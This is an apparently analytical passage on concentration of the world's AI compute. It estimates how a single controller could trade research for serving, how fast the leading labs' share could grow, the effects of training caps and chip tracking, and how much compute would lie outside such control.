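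A controller can quickly increase its capacity to serve customers by stopping research. The developer with 40 per cent of its chips on serving could then use 2.5 times as many for customers. Loading and starting a large model takes four to five minutes, so the switch could in principle take hours, though finding customers for the extra capacity would take longer. Total inference would grow less than 2.5-fold, because some research chips already run inference. If generation for reinforcement learning takes 30 per cent of research compute, the developer was already using 58 per cent of its chips for inference, so total inference would grow only 1.7-fold.

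If the developer stopped research, it would give up the improvements that research would have produced. David Roodman and Luke Emberson estimate that the cost of a fixed level of AI performance falls 47 per cent a quarter, which gives a rough idea of what those improvements are worth. At that rate, a developer that kept 60 per cent of its chips on research could serve 2.5 times as much from the other 40 per cent after a little over four months. At the slower rate in Zhu's price index, that would take about 15 months. Stopping research therefore makes more sense in a short emergency than in a long contest.

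Both rates include gains from better chips and other developers' ideas, which would continue without the controller's own research, so the true break-even point is later. But the rates leave out gains in capability. A developer that stopped research for a year would be competing with an old model against several newer ones.

### How long can the leaders keep outgrowing everyone else?

OpenAI and Anthropic have increased their compute faster than the world has, mostly by taking a larger share of it. Epoch AI calls the remaining share their headroom. In its example, two leaders start with 20 per cent of the world's compute and quadruple their stock every year while the world's stock triples. Their share then grows by a third each year:

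share after *t* years = 20% × (4/3)^*t*.

The leaders' share of total supply doubles in about two and a half years and passes 80 per cent within five. Soon afterwards they would have all of it, and could then grow only as fast as the supply did.

The result is sensitive to both growth rates. Epoch AI puts the world's growth at about 3.3-fold a year since 2022, but Li found only 2.6-fold in the latest year measured:

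| Leaders' yearly growth | World's yearly growth | Leaders' share after 5 years | Headroom runs out after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4-fold | 3.3-fold | 52% | 8.4 years |
| 4-fold | 3-fold | 84% | 5.6 years |
| 4-fold | 2.6-fold | 100% | 3.7 years |
| 3-fold | 2.6-fold | 41% | 11 years |

When the world's supply grows more slowly, the leaders' share rises faster, as long as they can still find chips and money. They may not be able to. *American AI Companies Can’t Get Enough Chips* (2026), a paper from the Washington think tank CNAS, argues that chip production became a binding constraint in 2026. If so, the leaders would have to outbid existing users for every extra chip.

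Once the headroom is gone, quadrupling every year would require the whole industry to quadruple. Epoch AI expects that capital spending would then have to more than double each year. If chips become 30 per cent more cost-effective annually, as they have in the past, spending would have to roughly triple. It would rise from $1 trillion in 2027 to about $9.5 trillion in 2029, close to a tenth of the world's current economic output. Epoch AI thinks this would be feasible only if AI were already speeding up economic growth dramatically. Progress would continue even in a slowdown, since constant spending still adds new chips every year.

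Dylan Patel, the founder of SemiAnalysis, expects the concentration to come sooner. In an interview with Dwarkesh Patel (2026), *Anthropic & OpenAI will have most of the world's compute by 2028*, he argues that the two companies can outbid everyone else because they earn more from each chip. *SemiAnalysis创始人：到2028年，全球大部分AI算力只属于两家公司* (许), a Chinese summary of the interview, gives the figures. A megawatt of computing capacity normally costs $10 million to $15 million, while Anthropic earns about $50 million from it. Dylan Patel says the two companies are taking about 30 per cent of new capacity in 2026 and will take 70 to 80 per cent in 2028.

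Those shares are consistent with the headline if supply keeps growing. Josh You's *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* puts the growth in quarterly sales at 2.5-fold a year. If that rate continues and the two companies take 30 per cent of new chips in 2026, 45 per cent in 2027 and 75 per cent in 2028, they will have about 60 per cent of the world's compute at the end of 2028. If sales instead stay at their 2026 level, the two companies will have only 44 per cent, because older chips will still make up a large part of the stock.

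The forecast for electricity is harder to believe. Dylan Patel expects each company to have more than 50 gigawatts in 2028, but all the world's AI data centres could draw only about 30 at the end of 2025. OpenAI's internal forecast for 2027 is in the "low double-digit" gigawatts, according to Epoch AI. If that means 12, OpenAI would have to more than quadruple its capacity in 2028 to reach Patel's figure, after growing about 2.5-fold a year.

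### Would one pool produce more than several?

A single controller could avoid work that rival developers now duplicate. The five largest developers used about 38 per cent of the pool. If half of that went to research, and final training runs took a tenth of the research compute, those runs used about 2 per cent of the pool. Training one leading model instead of five would free roughly 1.5 per cent of the pool.

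Experiments offer a larger saving. If half of each developer's other research duplicated work at the remaining four, eliminating the duplicates would free about 7 per cent of the pool. The figure of one half is a guess, because developers keep most of their experiments secret. Some repetition is also useful, since a second team may find a mistake in the first team's result or make an idea work where the first failed.

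Pooling reserves adds little at this scale, because the largest services already need hardly any spare capacity for random bursts. A merged pool would help more during outages. These now send one company's users to its rivals, but a single controller could run either company's model on whichever chips were working.

Unified control also makes larger projects possible. The five developers' combined chips would be 3.5 times OpenAI's stock, but they would be awkward to use for one pretraining run because they include Nvidia GPUs, Google TPUs and Amazon Trainium chips in many distant buildings. A project of thousands of separate agents could use them much more easily.

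A machine built for a single huge training run would have to be new, and few buyers could afford it. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* projected that the leading system in 2030 would have two million chips, cost $200 billion in hardware and need 9 gigawatts of power. That hardware cost is about five times Anthropic's annualized compute spending in the third quarter of 2026.

But a single controller would lose the information that prices provide. Rising rents for large clusters with fast links give builders a reason to add more of them. An actor that owned everything would have no rents to compare and would have to judge for itself which project needed chips most. Google already does this for its internal projects. A controller of all the world's compute would have to do so for four times as many chips as Google owns, and for users with much less in common.

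A single controller's mistakes would also affect the whole pool. Suppose the best split between research and serving is 50:50, and any decision-maker typically misses it by 20 percentage points. A single controller would then typically put the entire pool 20 points off. With five equal developers whose errors are independent, the pool's average split would typically be off by about 9 points. This benefit shrinks if developers copy each other, as they did when they all turned to coding agents.

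If one company supplied all the world's AI and was down 2 per cent of the time, as Anthropic was in April 2026, everyone would lose access for about a week a year in total. Several independent suppliers could be down just as much on average, but customers could usually switch if another supplier had spare capacity.

A company with no rivals to undercut it might also keep prices high, serve fewer people and use the remaining chips for its own research. Unified control could therefore increase the computing the pool does while reducing how much of it reaches the public.

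### Scenarios of unified control

AI 2027's compute forecast, published in April 2025, describes a future close to this. It projects that the leading company will use about 20 per cent of the world's AI compute by the end of 2027 and spend most of it internally:

| | 2024 | Last quarter of 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| Leading company's share of world compute | 5% | 20% |
| Its compute spent on outside customers | 33% | 13% |
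| On training runs | 40% | 20% |
| On research experiments | 4% | 35% |
| On generating synthetic data | 20% | 22% |
| On running AI researchers | 1% | 6% |

The company's serving would take 1.7 per cent of world compute in 2024 and 2.6 per cent in late 2027, according to the formula for a controller's ceiling. The company's share of the pool quadruples, but the share that serves its customers rises by only about half. The absolute amount for customers still grows from 75,000 H100-equivalents to 2 million, because the forecast has the world's stock growing to 100 million.

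The forecast has been fairly accurate so far on the size of the pool. It was for 18 million H100-equivalents worldwide at the end of 2025, and Epoch AI later estimated that about 20 million had been sold. The forecast share for the leading company around that time was 9 per cent, close to the 11 per cent that Epoch AI estimates for OpenAI.

AI 2027 was less accurate about how OpenAI would divide its compute. It expected outside customers to take 30 per cent in 2025, but OpenAI spent about half of its compute budget on serving. Anthropic's share, less than a third in the first half of 2026, is closer to the 28 per cent forecast for that year. Dylan Patel also sees leading developers moving compute from customers back to research, because they expect improving their own models to pay better than selling tokens.

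In AI 2027, China's government pools the country's compute. China's share of the world's compute stays at roughly an eighth, but the part used to develop advanced AI rises from about 2 per cent of the world total to 12 per cent. At the end of 2025 China had about 2 million H100-equivalents, so a unified national project would have had slightly more compute than OpenAI. Much of that stock depends on foreign supply. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports that smuggled chips made up roughly a third of it, and that Huawei will produce less than 4 per cent as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026.

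Other writers propose that a group of countries should steer the pool. *The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026) argues that AI infrastructure will shape the global balance of power and that democracies have only a short time to pull ahead. CNAS makes a related case for the United States alone, arguing that the scarcity of chips gives the government more leverage over who gets them and more reason to see that each goes to its most valuable use. CNAS also worries that rising chip costs will price out researchers and scientists, who can't outbid AI companies.

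Countries with few chips worry about being cut off. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast*, which builds on AI 2027's, argues that foreign companies and governments would hesitate to cut off a continent that owned a meaningful share of the world's AI compute. On this view, dividing the pool among several owners has value even if it produces no extra tokens, because it gives each owner bargaining power.

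### What a cap on training would do

Governments or developers could agree to limit training instead of taking control of the chips. Any compute that a cap removes from research must go to serving or stand idle. How much that is depends on what the cap covers. This table assumes that final training runs take a tenth of research compute, and that all the freed chips go to serving:

| What the cap stops | Rise in serving if it had half the chips | Rise in serving if it had a third |
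|---|---|---|
| Final training runs only | 10% | 20% |
| Half of all research | 50% | 100% |
| All research | 100% | 200% |

A cap on final training runs alone frees few chips. A broader cap on training would change the market much more. Serving would become cheaper, or developers could let each model reason for longer. Customers would lose nothing at first, because existing models would stay as capable as before, but later they would miss out on the better models that developers would otherwise have trained.

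Developers would also try to get around a narrow cap. If a limit on pretraining loss pushed them towards heavier reinforcement learning, as Anthropic's Jared Kaplan expects, the shift would free chips suited to pretraining but worsen the shortage of fast memory.

Over several years, a cap might also reduce the number of chips. Developers order so many partly because they expect research to produce models worth selling. If a cap made that research impossible, they might build fewer data centres, and serving would gain less than the table suggests.

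A supervisor enforcing such a cap would have to know what the chips were doing, but current proposals for tracking chips deal mostly with where they are. *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026) discusses ways to verify a chip's location, which American policymakers want to do to enforce export controls. It cites an estimate that smugglers took more than 450,000 advanced chips into China in 2024 and 2025. A location check could reveal some of those, but it wouldn't show whether a chip in a licensed data centre was training a model or serving one.

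Power consumption is one clue, since a large pretraining run makes a site's demand pulse unless the operator smooths it. Generation for reinforcement learning would be harder to spot because it consists of decode, as serving does. An inspector would probably need access to the developer's records and software, at least for a cap that covered reinforcement learning.

### Chips and models beyond the controller's reach

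If one actor had controlled 80 per cent of the world's compute at the end of 2025, about 3 million H100-equivalents would still have been outside its control, almost twice what OpenAI used. Companies other than the five big owners held 29 per cent of the world's compute, or nearly 6 million H100-equivalents. Some of these smaller clouds rent mainly to the leading developers, so not all of that capacity is independent.

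Open-weight models make chips outside the pool useful, since anyone with enough hardware can download and run them. Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies* reports that these models lag the best closed ones by only six to seven months in cyber capabilities. Bogaart and colleagues describe an Epoch AI test in which the open-weight model GLM 5.3 used published security fixes to build working attacks on six versions of the Firefox browser. Each attack cost about $1,000, roughly the price of renting one Nvidia B200 for five days, so controlling most of the world's chips would not prevent a project that small.

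It does limit how many such projects can run at once, although the limit is high. One per cent of the compute running at the end of 2025 equals about 65,000 GB300s. Those could run nearly 4 million agents at the density Nvidia reported for DeepSeek V4 Pro, or about 1.4 million at the lower density in the faster AgentX run.

Very large models are harder to run outside a data centre. For illustration, a powerful personal computer might have 128 gigabytes of memory that it can read at 500 gigabytes per second. A model with 31 billion weights takes up 15.5 gigabytes at four bits per weight. The computer would have to read all of them for each token, so it could generate at most 32 tokens per second. That is about as fast as some commercial services were in spring 2026, and fast enough for one person or one agent. Kimi K2.6 reads about as much for each token, but all its weights together take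 up 500 gigabytes, so they wouldn't fit in the computer's memory.

The computer also produces far fewer tokens each time it reads the weights than a data centre does, because it serves only one user. But its owner has already paid for it and may leave it idle for most of the day. If 100 million people had such machines, they could run 100 million agents on small models without using any of the controller's chips. The controller could still withhold the weights of the most capable models, so personal devices would reduce its control over everyday tasks much more than over the hardest ones.
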